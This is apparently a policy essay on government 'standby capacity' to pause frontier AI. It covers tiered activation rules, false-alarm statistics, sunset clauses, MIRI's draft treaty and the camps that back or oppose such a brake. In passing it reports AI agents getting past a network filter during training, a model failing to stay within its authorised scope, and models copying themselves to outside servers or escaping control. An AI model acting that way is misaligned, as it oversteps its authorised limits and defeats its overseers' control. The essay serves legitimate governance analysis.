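Critics of standby capacity should not blame it for restrictions that would have happened anyway. The June order came without any purpose-built halt power, so needless restrictions are possible even if nobody builds one. Suppose that, when the danger is absent, an unprepared government has a 20 per cent chance of imposing a restriction that costs 100, and a prepared one has a 35 per cent chance of imposing a more precise restriction that costs 30. Preparation then makes needless restrictions more common but lowers their expected cost from 20 to 10.5. If the prepared government's restriction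 also costs 100, the expected cost rises to 35.

For a power held over a decade, values of *q* from 0.1 to 0.4 are a reasonable range for testing a proposal, though this range is based on judgement rather than measurement. In the original example, with a 10 per cent chance of danger and a government that always acts in time, building the capacity is worthwhile throughout the range. If the government acts in time in only half of cases, building is worthwhile only in the lower part of the range, and if the chance of danger is 2 per cent, it is not worthwhile anywhere in the range.

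The components of standby capacity probably affect *q* in different ways. A legal power that one person can use quickly tends to raise it. Monitoring and skilled evaluators can lower it by showing that a feared danger is absent, but only if the people who decide listen to them. CAISI's work had little influence on the June order. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards by the end of June and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

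## Writing the rules for starting and ending restrictions

When the US government issued its order against Anthropic in June 2026, it had published no rule on what evidence would justify the order or what would end it. An activation rule settles both before an emergency. It has to specify what evidence counts, who decides, what the government restricts, for how long, and how the restriction ends.

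### A ladder from reporting to a halt

A government can start with mild measures and go further only as the evidence gets stronger. The steps below are a rough example, and a legislature would choose its own conditions. In this example, three separate teams test each developer's newest model every quarter, using different methods.

| Step | What the government requires | Begins when | Ends when |
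|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers declare training runs, test results and serious incidents | A developer plans a run above a set amount of compute | The run is over and the developer has filed its results |
| Inspections | Inspectors check compute logs and test teams get fuller access | One of the three tests gives a warning, or a developer reports a serious incident | Two quarters pass without a warning and inspectors can explain the incident |
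| Cap on training | No run may exceed the largest one already completed | Two of the three tests find a model close to a dangerous capability | Outside testers fail to break the developers' safeguards, or 90 days pass without a renewal |
| Halt | Nobody trains more capable models, but existing services continue | Two of the three tests find the dangerous capability itself, and the head of government signs an order | The legislature declines to renew it, or developers meet the published conditions for resuming |

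More burdensome steps require stronger evidence. When a halt ends, the cap still applies until its own exit condition is met, so a government that lifts a halt too early keeps some protection. The law should also let officials skip steps in a clear emergency, such as when a model has copied itself to outside servers.

The cap becomes weaker as algorithms improve, so officials would have to lower it regularly or treat it as a way to gain a few months.

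### What evidence counts

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains the best-known form of activation rule, the if-then commitment. A developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, and to delaying its work if those protections are not ready. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

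His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice could give someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months a substantial chance (say, more than 10 per cent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even keep the model.

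People who disagree about how soon such a model will appear can still agree on this rule, because protections start when the model appears, and until then the rule imposes little more than the cost of testing.

Testing for a tripwire is difficult because the ideal experiment would ask novices to build a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, which nobody can safely do. Researchers could instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen, or learn which steps need advice by having a human expert play the part of a future model. In 2024 most tests were much simpler, such as biology questions that are far easier than guiding someone through the work. A model that fails such a test probably lacks the dangerous capability, but passing doesn't show that a model has it.

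Easy tests stop being useful once every new model passes them, and harder tests have limits too. METR measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) it calls results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A law that imposed a cap once models reached 40 hours would have had no reliable test for that threshold. Legislators would do better to define the dangerous capability in the statute and let a technical body replace the tests, though that gives the body considerable discretion.

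Tests can also miss a capability that better prompts, further training or extra tools would reveal. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that the protections apply when tests suggest the tripwire is near. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* implies that effective compute in the largest runs grows 10- to 30-fold a year. If officials test once a quarter and need another quarter to act, effective compute could grow 3- to 5.5-fold between the last reassuring test and the restriction, so the buffer has to be at least that large.

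Even a good capability test requires a finished or partly trained model, so its evidence may come too late to prevent the creation of a dangerous one. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore use compute as the main trigger, because officials can check the size of a planned run before it starts. They add that the tests cover only dangers that someone has already thought of. They would use the tests to adjust the compute threshold, lowering it when a new model matches an older one's performance with less compute. The European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval.

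The ladder uses compute to trigger reports and tests to trigger stronger steps. But nobody can identify a clear point of no return, so no trigger can guarantee that a restriction begins in time. Karnofsky thinks if-then rules work poorly for harms that build up through many small incidents.

### False alarms

Suppose officials test for a dangerous capability every quarter, and the test wrongly reports it 2 per cent of the time. They run 20 tests in five years, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

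1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup> = 33 per cent

If they act only when two independent tests agree, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent, per quarter and to 0.8 per cent over five years. But if each test detects a real danger 90 per cent of the time, both will detect it only 81 per cent of the time.

A third test gives a better compromise. The last column of the table uses the earlier example, in which the danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real. It assumes the government restricts AI after every alarm, has one chance to detect a real danger, and restricts needlessly at most once.

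| The government acts when | False alarm within five years | Real danger detected | Net value of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only test gives an alarm | 33 per cent | 90 per cent | 10 |
| Either of two tests does | 55 per cent | 99 per cent | −5 |
| Both of two tests do | 0.8 per cent | 81 per cent | 35 |
| Two of three tests do | 2.3 per cent | 97 per cent | 41 |

A sensitive rule that would be wasteful for triggering a halt can be reasonable for triggering an inspection. If a false alarm only brings inspectors to a site for a week, a 55 per cent chance of a false alarm over five years is tolerable because the rule misses almost nothing.

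More models also mean more false alarms. With five developers, officials would run 100 tests in five years. The chance of a false alarm in that time would be 87 per cent with one test per model and 11 per cent with the two-of-three rule. Alarms are also less reliable when dangerous models are rare. If a dangerous model exists in one quarter out of 200, an alarm is right about 18 per cent of the time with a single test and about 80 per cent with the two-of-three rule.

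These figures assume that the tests are independent, but different teams could use the same questions, and a model might have memorised the answers from its training data. If half of one test's false alarms have a cause that also triggers a false alarm in the other, requiring both reduces the five-year chance of a false alarm only to about 18 per cent, instead of 0.8. The error rates of 2 and 10 per cent are also assumptions. Officials could estimate the first by testing models that everyone considers harmless, but they have no collection of dangerous models for measuring the second.

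### Automatic, discretionary and mixed triggers

An automatic trigger starts a restriction as soon as the evidence meets the condition. Ministers cannot delay the restriction to please a company, and a rival state can predict what will happen. But companies bear the consequences of every testing error, and developers have a reason to train models that do well on the test without being safer.

With a discretionary trigger, an official decides whether the situation justifies a restriction. The official can ignore an obvious error and respond to a danger that no test covers. The June 2026 order shows the risk of too much discretion. Discretion can also produce the opposite error, where a government never acts because it fears losing ground to a rival.

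Mixed forms can correct either weakness, depending on how the law combines the evidence and the decision:

- The restriction starts automatically but lapses within two weeks unless officials confirm it. This reduces the risk that nobody acts.
- Officials may act only if the tests give an alarm, and they must also sign an order. This reduces the risk of needless use.
- An alarm forces officials to publish, within ten days, either an order or their reasons for refusing. This leaves them free but makes inaction visible.

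The automatic start suits a cap on training because a government can reverse the cap with fairly little disruption. A halt is more disruptive, so the ladder requires a signature as well as the evidence.

Someone also has to judge whether the evidence meets the condition. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024) proposes letting the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, China and other countries decide when models are too close to escaping human control. A commenter objected that this leaves the institutes to settle the crucial details later. The objection is fair, but legislators cannot write a test for models that do not exist yet. They can define the danger, set a maximum length for a restriction, and require the institute to publish its finding so that ministers cannot ignore it unnoticed.

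### Companies that write their own triggers

AI companies adopted if-then commitments before any government did, and events in 2026 tested them. According to Karnofsky's 2024 description of their policies, Anthropic promised to pause deployment and development if it could not keep its safety commitments, and OpenAI said it would stop developing any model that remained "critical", the highest of its four risk levels, even with safeguards.

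Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Karnofsky had anticipated the problem and suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause, which would release a developer if a less careful rival was close to building a stronger model. If the clause is there from the start, outsiders know how far they can rely on the promise. Anthropic instead changed the terms later, when the promise had become harder to keep.

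On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest level, for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model, and two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

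The release may not have broken the 2024 rule, which applied to a model's risk after safeguards. But it surprised anyone who had taken "critical" to mean that development would stop. OpenAI wrote the levels, judged which one Astra had reached and decided that its own safeguards were adequate.

OpenAI also paused some training in 2026 and accepted delays as a result. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced a pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. In September, after an agent got past a network filter during training, OpenAI announced a much wider pause. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.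 Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes stop voluntarily. However, OpenAI imposed the training pauses mainly after its agents had already done something they should not have, and it set its own terms for restarting. To prevent a harm that must not happen even once, a government would need a trigger that works before an incident.

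A voluntary commitment that a company can rewrite shows what the company intends today, but it is least reliable when keeping it is about to become burdensome. Karnofsky never expected voluntary commitments to be enough. He wanted regulators to be stricter with developers than developers would be with themselves, and he thought the first regulations might be practical about two years after he wrote, in autumn 2026. As an interim measure, a law could let companies write their own triggers but require 90 days' public notice before they weakened one, with the old rule binding in the meantime.

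A legislature can repeal an activation rule, just as a company can rewrite a promise on its website, but the legislature has to debate and vote in public, which takes longer.

### What to restrict

The restriction should match the evidence that triggered it. If tests show that a model can help with cyberattacks, officials can limit those functions or restrict them to vetted users. If tests show that a model could escape its developer's control, safeguards against harmful requests would help little, and officials would have to restrict where the model runs and whether the developer can train a stronger one. The June order's ban by nationality was a poor match for the evidence.

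Publishing a model's weights should have its own trigger, because nobody can undo it. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards. But Karnofsky notes that open models have especially large benefits. He thinks a risk might justify stronger security for a company's private models without justifying a ban on open ones.

The rule should also state whether it applies to one company or to all of them. Stopping one developer helps its rivals, and a developer that expects this has a reason to hide bad test results. If a bad result at one company leads to the same cap for every company, the company that reports it loses less ground to its rivals.

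### How long, and who has to act to end it

Ending a restriction is easier if it lapses unless someone renews it. In practice, emergencies under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976 continue unless someone ends them. The Act requires Congress to review each emergency every six months and provides a fast procedure for ending it, in which a simple majority in each chamber is enough to reach a final vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). But the president can veto the result, so in practice Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers, as Aftergood explains in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* (2019).

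A vote in February 2026 shows how high that barrier is. The House voted 219 to 211, according to USQuery's *HJRES-72*, to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canadian goods. Overriding a veto with the same number voting would have taken 287 votes, 68 more than the resolution got. The text of U.S. Congress' *H.J. Res. 72* (2026) shows that the Senate received the resolution the day after the House vote and sent it to its Finance Committee. Eight days after that, the businesses that had sued achieved more than the House majority had, when the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs.

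A bill called the ARTICLE ONE Act would reverse the default. Under its 2019 version, an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The Office of Rep. Roy (2026) published a new version in June. Under that version, an emergency would end on its expiry date unless Congress or the president ended it sooner.

A sunset clause sets a date on which a power or restriction lapses unless someone renews it. American price controls ended in 1974 because of one. But legislators may renew a restriction out of habit, or a deadlocked legislature may let a justified one lapse. Officials may also replace an expired order with an identical one, so the law has to forbid them from doing so without new evidence. And an approaching expiry date can rush a government into using a power, as may have happened with the sanctions on Iran.

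In 2004, Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional lawyer, proposed a remedy for habitual renewal, with terrorism in mind. In the short version of his argument published in The American Prospect, a president acting alone could declare an emergency for only a week or two. A majority of both chambers could then extend it for two months. The next extension would need 60 per cent, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent.

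| Extension | Share required | Votes in a full House of 435 | Votes in a full Senate of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two months | Majority | 218 | 51 |
| Months 3 and 4 | 60 per cent | 261 | 60 |
| Months 5 and 6 | 70 per cent | 305 | 70 |
| Each later two months | 80 per cent | 348 | 80 |

Ackerman says he is not committed to the exact percentages. He wants to make an emergency hard to sustain unless nearly everyone still sees the need for it. He would also give opposition members most of the seats on the committees that oversee it, because a government that needs their votes has a reason to hide its mistakes from them.

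His rule fits AI less well than terrorism. The fear that follows an attack usually fades if no other attack comes, whereas the danger from AI training might grow during a halt as algorithms improve. After six months, 21 senators could end a halt that the other 79 considered essential, and AI companies would know whom to lobby. The scheme suits the opening months, when the government acts on disputed evidence with broad powers. To extend a halt beyond that, the legislature should have to pass an ordinary law with narrow limits and its own expiry date. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, distrust any suggestion of setting the constitution aside in an emergency, and a quick return to ordinary law would partly address that concern.

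Besides setting a time limit, the rule should list what would justify lifting the restriction early and specify who has to prove it. If developers must prove that a model is safe, the restriction may never end, because, as Karnofsky concedes, testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. If the government must prove that the danger continues, a halt makes its task harder by stopping the training that would produce new evidence. A workable division is to make the government justify each renewal of a general halt and a developer justify each large training run it wants to resume.

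Outside testers should change their methods between rounds of an exit test. If each round detects 90 per cent of dangerous models, a dangerous model has a 1 per cent chance of passing two rounds, but only if the rounds are independent. A test that misses a model's capability in March may miss it for the same reason in June.

### The triggers in MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a full set of triggers in treaty language. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions.

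| Measure | What starts it | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | The agreement enters into force | States, by joining | No end date |
| Urgent change to a compute limit | Delay would create a security risk | Director-General | After 30 days, unless the Council approves it |
| Pause of a training run, or a class of runs | Monitoring shows "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour | Technical body | When the body considers the run safe |
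| Inspection of a suspected site | Credible information about dangerous AI activities | Council, by consensus | No set length |
| Protective action, such as sabotage or a military strike | Credible evidence of a banned attempt to build superintelligence | Any member state | When the coalition certifies that the activity has stopped, or the acting state decides that the threat has passed |

The 30-day rule is the best of these. One official can act at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments want it. The power to pause a training run has no such limit, and the draft does not define "worrisome". Only a veto by either country could stop the technical body from keeping a run paused for years.

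The standard of evidence for protective action is low. Any member state could decide for itself that the evidence was credible, although it would have to keep its action proportionate and, except in emergencies, try measures such as sanctions first. The definitions lower the standard further by treating all unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that secretly repeated the training of DeepSeek-R1 could therefore give another state grounds to consider an attack. The Council would review each action, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

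The rule for ending the ban is mostly missing. The paper suggests conditions for lifting it, including a research field with years of success in making AI systems safe, agreement that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse, but it leaves the details open. The articles provide only for a review conference every three years and amendments by consensus, so either government could keep the ban in force indefinitely after the other concluded the danger was over. A government could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

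Much of this severity comes from the need to convince each side that the other has stopped too. MIRI's team estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The draft therefore requires inspectors from both countries to approve each medium-sized training run in person. It also gives inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. The Council has to approve these visits by consensus, so the United States or China could refuse one on its own territory. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services to notice what the other was hiding.

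A national activation rule faces the same problem. A rival government will not believe a halt is real just because an American institute says an American model failed a secret test. The two governments could agree on the tests beforehand and let each other's experts watch them. They could also stop in stages, with each side shutting down a tenth of its training clusters and continuing only after the other has confirmed the shutdown. A side that discovered cheating at the first stage would have lost only a few weeks of work on a tenth of its clusters. If MIRI's estimate of six months is roughly right, a domestic halt could begin without a partner, but the law should allow an extension beyond six months only if the nearest rival's restraint has been verified.

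## Who supports building it, and for what reasons

To pass activation rules, a legislature needs votes from people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. In 2026, supporters of standby capacity included researchers who wanted a long halt and executives who intended to keep building stronger models. Some opponents wanted restrictions immediately. Others thought governments should prepare society to withstand harm from AI instead of controlling who can develop it.

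### People who want the means ready

MIRI's researchers favour a halt that might last decades, so for them the capacity is worth building mainly because someone may use it.

A much larger group asks for less. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that more than 1,100 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter on 28 July 2026. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatures. Deseret News (2026) put the number at 1,376 in August and reported that at least a quarter of the signatories were anonymous.

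The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories see a real risk that AI would then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They think that society may need "the option to buy time" but that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

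The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean W. Ball, who says he signed, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "much faster than even today's", as quoted by the blogger Zvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. OpenAI endorsed the idea for "some point in the future". Anthropic welcomed tools that include "the ability to slow" AI development, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Anthropic's interest follows from its own research in *When AI builds itself*, which warns that AI systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control.

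The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so critics can hardly dismiss them as not understanding the technology. But their companies also have a commercial interest, because a tool that slows everyone at once protects the leaders from being overtaken. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. The letter doesn't name a specific tool, so the signatures are not evidence of support for any particular design. A signatory could be thinking of anything from an agreement between companies to a switch inside every chip.

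Vitalik Buterin supports standby capacity, although he writes in *d/acc* that technology and economic growth have been enormously good for humanity and that any delay does great harm. He also thinks a general slowdown is unstable, because whoever cheats most successfully gets ahead. But he takes seriously the possibility that superintelligent AI is only about five years away, and in that case he would accept the pause button he proposes if liability rules seemed too weak. He expects the button to do little harm to developers before anyone presses it.

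In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centres. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (Basu) reports that Buterin replied it would be better to build the pause button and use it later, if the risks became more acute. Buterin also wanted the debate to distinguish very large data centres from small or decentralised systems, which he would leave alone.

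Some people who study regulation support building this capacity. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, begin their essay *Radical Optionality* with a dilemma for policymakers, who could forfeit AI's benefits by regulating too much or endanger the public by regulating too little. Some members of Congress are also interested. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions bipartisan legislation in 2026 that raised the possibility of government action to shut down dangerous AI systems.

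### People who want restrictions now

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill on 25 March 2026 to stop the construction of AI data centres. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), Sanders says he does not want a handful of billionaires to decide the future of the economy, democracy and humanity. Ocasio-Cortez points to surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills.

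The sponsors believe most of these harms are already happening, so standby capacity has little appeal for them. Its quasi-option value comes from waiting for better information, and someone who thinks the evidence is already sufficient gains nothing by waiting and suffers more harm in the meantime.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would forbid building or upgrading AI data centres. The ban covers sites used for AI at scale and sites above 20 megawatts with very dense or liquid-cooled equipment. The House received its own version on 24 June, according to U.S. Congress records.

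The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws on a long list of subjects and one of those laws expressly lifted it. The laws would have to provide for federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and share the wealth that AI companies generate. They would also have to ensure that new data centres did not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change. Deadlock in Congress would therefore keep the moratorium in force even if researchers had solved every safety problem, whereas under a sunset clause deadlock would let it expire.

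The bill would restrict the construction of data centres, but developers could keep training models in the ones they already have. Even if the moratorium stopped all growth in the compute used for training, better algorithms would keep making models more capable. A moratorium could slow AI development considerably, but it would give officials no way to stop a dangerous training run.

The bill would also ban exports of American hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, would have such laws at first. The sponsors hope the ban will stop a global race, but foreign governments might respond by buying Chinese chips, which American officials would find harder to track.

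In August 2026 Sanders went further and asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development immediately. His letter, reproduced by Zvi, quoted each company's earlier promise to stop in certain circumstances and said those circumstances had arrived. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving likewise argued that nobody at a frontier developer should be working on stronger models. Irving rejects the letter's premise that companies cannot stop alone, because he thinks the danger is now great enough to justify stopping alone and that one company's stop would make it easier for others to follow.

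### People who prefer resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did. They favour policies that build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose most "nonproliferation", meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or a ban on publishing model weights.

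They expect nonproliferation to become harder to enforce as knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper, forcing governments to adopt increasingly harsh measures. A single leaked model can also defeat the whole policy. If only a few companies may build powerful AI, those companies gain market power, and only their researchers have the deep access that safety research needs.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best private ones, so restricting the private ones gains little time. It favors putting the effort into helping hospitals, schools and power companies find flaws in their software, and into screening orders for synthetic DNA. It also cites the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which courts and later administrations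 largely undid. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

The argument about months is strongest against attempts to keep existing capabilities from criminals. It is weaker against a halt that applies to every developer, which is meant to prevent a new capability from appearing at all and so leave no stronger model for others to catch up with. Falling training costs are a problem for both policies. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues think chips are such a bottleneck, and they are probably right about the first training of a very large model. Kapoor and Narayanan have the better argument once a model exists and people can copy it.

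Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject every restriction. They call export controls on chips "a modest intervention", though they doubt that these keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. They also think voluntary tests before a model's release could give defenders time to prepare. A government action counts as more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, the more it has of three features:

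- it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen;
- it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

A chip register would have the first two features in a mild form, since honest owners would have to report their chips because of a danger that may never appear. It would avoid the third if Congress created it by ordinary law. A power for one official to stop training by decree would have all three. Kapoor and Narayanan also insist that anyone who proposes extraordinary measures state where they would stop, since otherwise the demands will keep growing. A precise activation rule would partly meet that requirement.

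In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass humans. Narayanan and Kapoor think humans will outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least 50 years, while three members of the *AI 2027* team gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can.

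Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists several policies that both sides support. Under these policies, frontier developers would have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors would test models during and after training, and whistleblowers would have stronger protection. Governments would hire technical experts to follow the industry and would watch for any company that secretly uses AI to improve its AI very quickly. The statement does not mention registering, locating or limiting chips.

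One of Narayanan and Kapoor's other recommendations could make standby capacity less useful. They advise governments to promote open model releases cautiously for now, while improving their "readiness to change course" if AI develops differently. But nobody can recall a published model, so changing course might not achieve much after a government had followed this advice for several years. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict, writing that open releases help to govern a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

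### A president who refuses brakes

President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. This is a serious obstacle for the letter's signatories, who addressed their request to his government. Axios reports that Altman had already talked to White House officials in July about the need to slow AI development.

The administration's actions are less consistent than the president's words. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and it uses records and location checks to enforce its export controls. Its officials therefore already accept some of the tools that a halt would need, but they want to use them to keep American chips away from rivals. A halt would also require the United States to restrain its own companies.

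### Which measures each side accepts

Apparent agreement may disappear once a government has to choose what to build. The table shows what each side has written about four measures. "Not mentioned" does not mean that the side's members oppose the measure.

| Position | Chip register | Location checks | Inspectors | Controls in chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buterin | Cites it as a way to make a pause possible | Cites them as a way to make a pause possible | Random inspections of hardware | Yes, as his preferred method |
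| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | No, but public reports on each data centre | Not mentioned | Yes, to check compliance | Not mentioned |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, including the joint statement | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Independent auditors and government experts | Not mentioned, but they oppose most limits on who can have powerful AI |

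Inspection has the widest support. The agreement on gathering information covers models and developers, but hardly extends to who owns chips and where they are. Only MIRI and Buterin mention a chip register or location checks, and only they want controls in chips.

Even supporters of inspection want inspectors to do different jobs. MIRI's inspectors would count chips and confirm that training had stopped. Buterin's would check that hardware contained the required control. Under the Sanders bill, the Energy Department could inspect data centres to verify reports on matters such as electricity, water, noise and wages. Narayanan and Kapoor want auditors to assess how safe a model is. Someone trained for one of these jobs would need further training to do another.

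A legislature could still combine some of them. The Sanders bill's quarterly reports would cover the energy use and financing of each large data centre, and officials running a chip register could use that information to find undeclared clusters. But the reports would be public, and many data-centre owners would prefer to keep such details secret.

Nobody can tell how many of the letter's signatories support a chip register or controls until they choose specific tools. Some proposals need no new hardware. Zvi reports that the *AI 2027* team has suggested requiring developers to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety, or to justify in writing why a model is safe. Officials could enforce the first rule only if inspectors could read compute logs and tell safety research from other work.

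### Why people who disagree about the danger can agree to build

People can support preparing for a restriction without agreeing on when to impose it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi credits the success of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter partly to this distinction. People could sign the letter without believing there was already enough evidence to act or endorsing a particular view of the danger.

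Two of the signatories have very different expectations of AI. Drake Thomas of Anthropic puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 per cent, though he calls the number very approximate. Ball thinks that with even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well. Both can support the same preparation, because Ball regards it as part of that prudence and Thomas regards it as a small step towards something much stronger.

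The earlier example shows why supporters' estimates of the danger can vary so widely. If a government always recognises a real danger in time and never restricts AI needlessly, building the capacity is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 1 per cent. If there is a 30 per cent chance of needless restriction, that threshold rises to about 7 per cent. People who think the danger is unlikely can therefore support the capacity only if they trust the government not to overuse it, while people who think the danger is more likely can tolerate more misuse.

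Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept this calculation. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Hiring government experts clearly meets that standard. Controls built into chips are much more doubtful, because a hidden flaw could cause harm even if AI never became dangerous.

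If a government measured how much AI research was being done by AI systems, it would also collect evidence that both groups consider relevant, even if they disagreed about what to do next. In a passage that the joint statement quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve rapid self-improvement. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

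### Where the agreement breaks down

The supporters want to control different things. MIRI's plan mainly limits training, while the letter's signatories want to pace automated AI research. The Institute for Progress's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* presents the use of AI to design better AI as the biggest question in the debate. Automated AI research runs largely as inference, and dangerous inference is much harder for inspectors to detect than a new training run. A government could therefore build the capacity to stop large training runs and still be unable to slow the automated research that most worries the signatories.

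MIRI and Ball also disagree about how fast AI should advance. MIRI would stop the training of more capable models, perhaps for decades, whereas Ball would allow faster progress than today's. Both could use the same chip register and team of inspectors, but they would want almost opposite rules for when restrictions take effect. Ball's rule might restrict nothing until AI research had accelerated sharply, and MIRI thinks that might be too late.

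People also disagree about cost, since chip owners and taxpayers would pay for standby capacity even if nobody used it. Kapoor and Narayanan think investing in resilience would be far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation and would help wherever a threat came from. They also concede that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly, and they suspect this is why quick action by the president looks attractive. A government could fund both resilience and standby capacity, but officials assigned to count chips would not be available to help hospitals secure their computers.

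The hardest disagreement is over who should hold the power. MIRI would give it to a council led by the United States and China. Buterin would give it to three international bodies that must all agree. Sanders wants Congress to decide when construction may resume. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted by Zvi, prefers an agreement among AI companies, with a narrow exemption from competition law so that they could coordinate delays. Hammond would deal with China later.

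Each arrangement would worry some other supporter. A company agreement could let the leading developers shut out smaller rivals, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor fear from nonproliferation. Buterin distrusts central authorities because he thinks they are often the source of the danger. Hammond replies that leaving companies uncoordinated also carries a risk, because an uncontrolled acceleration of AI research could concentrate power in very few hands. That is a reason to want some brake on AI research, but it doesn't show that company executives should control that brake.

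Each side also suspects the other's intentions. People who fear overuse can note that the letter's signatories asked for tools to use later, yet Deseret News described their request as "Slow down", and Sanders cited their call for "a pause button" while demanding an immediate pause. Those who fear that no government will ever act can cite OpenAI, which places the need for slower development at some unspecified time in the future, and Anthropic, which has already weakened one promise to pause.

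Stricter conditions for starting a restriction would reassure people who fear overuse but worry those who fear inaction. Better evaluators could reassure both groups, because officials would be more likely to notice a real danger and less likely to act on a false alarm. That may be why people who agree on little else propose some form of inspection.
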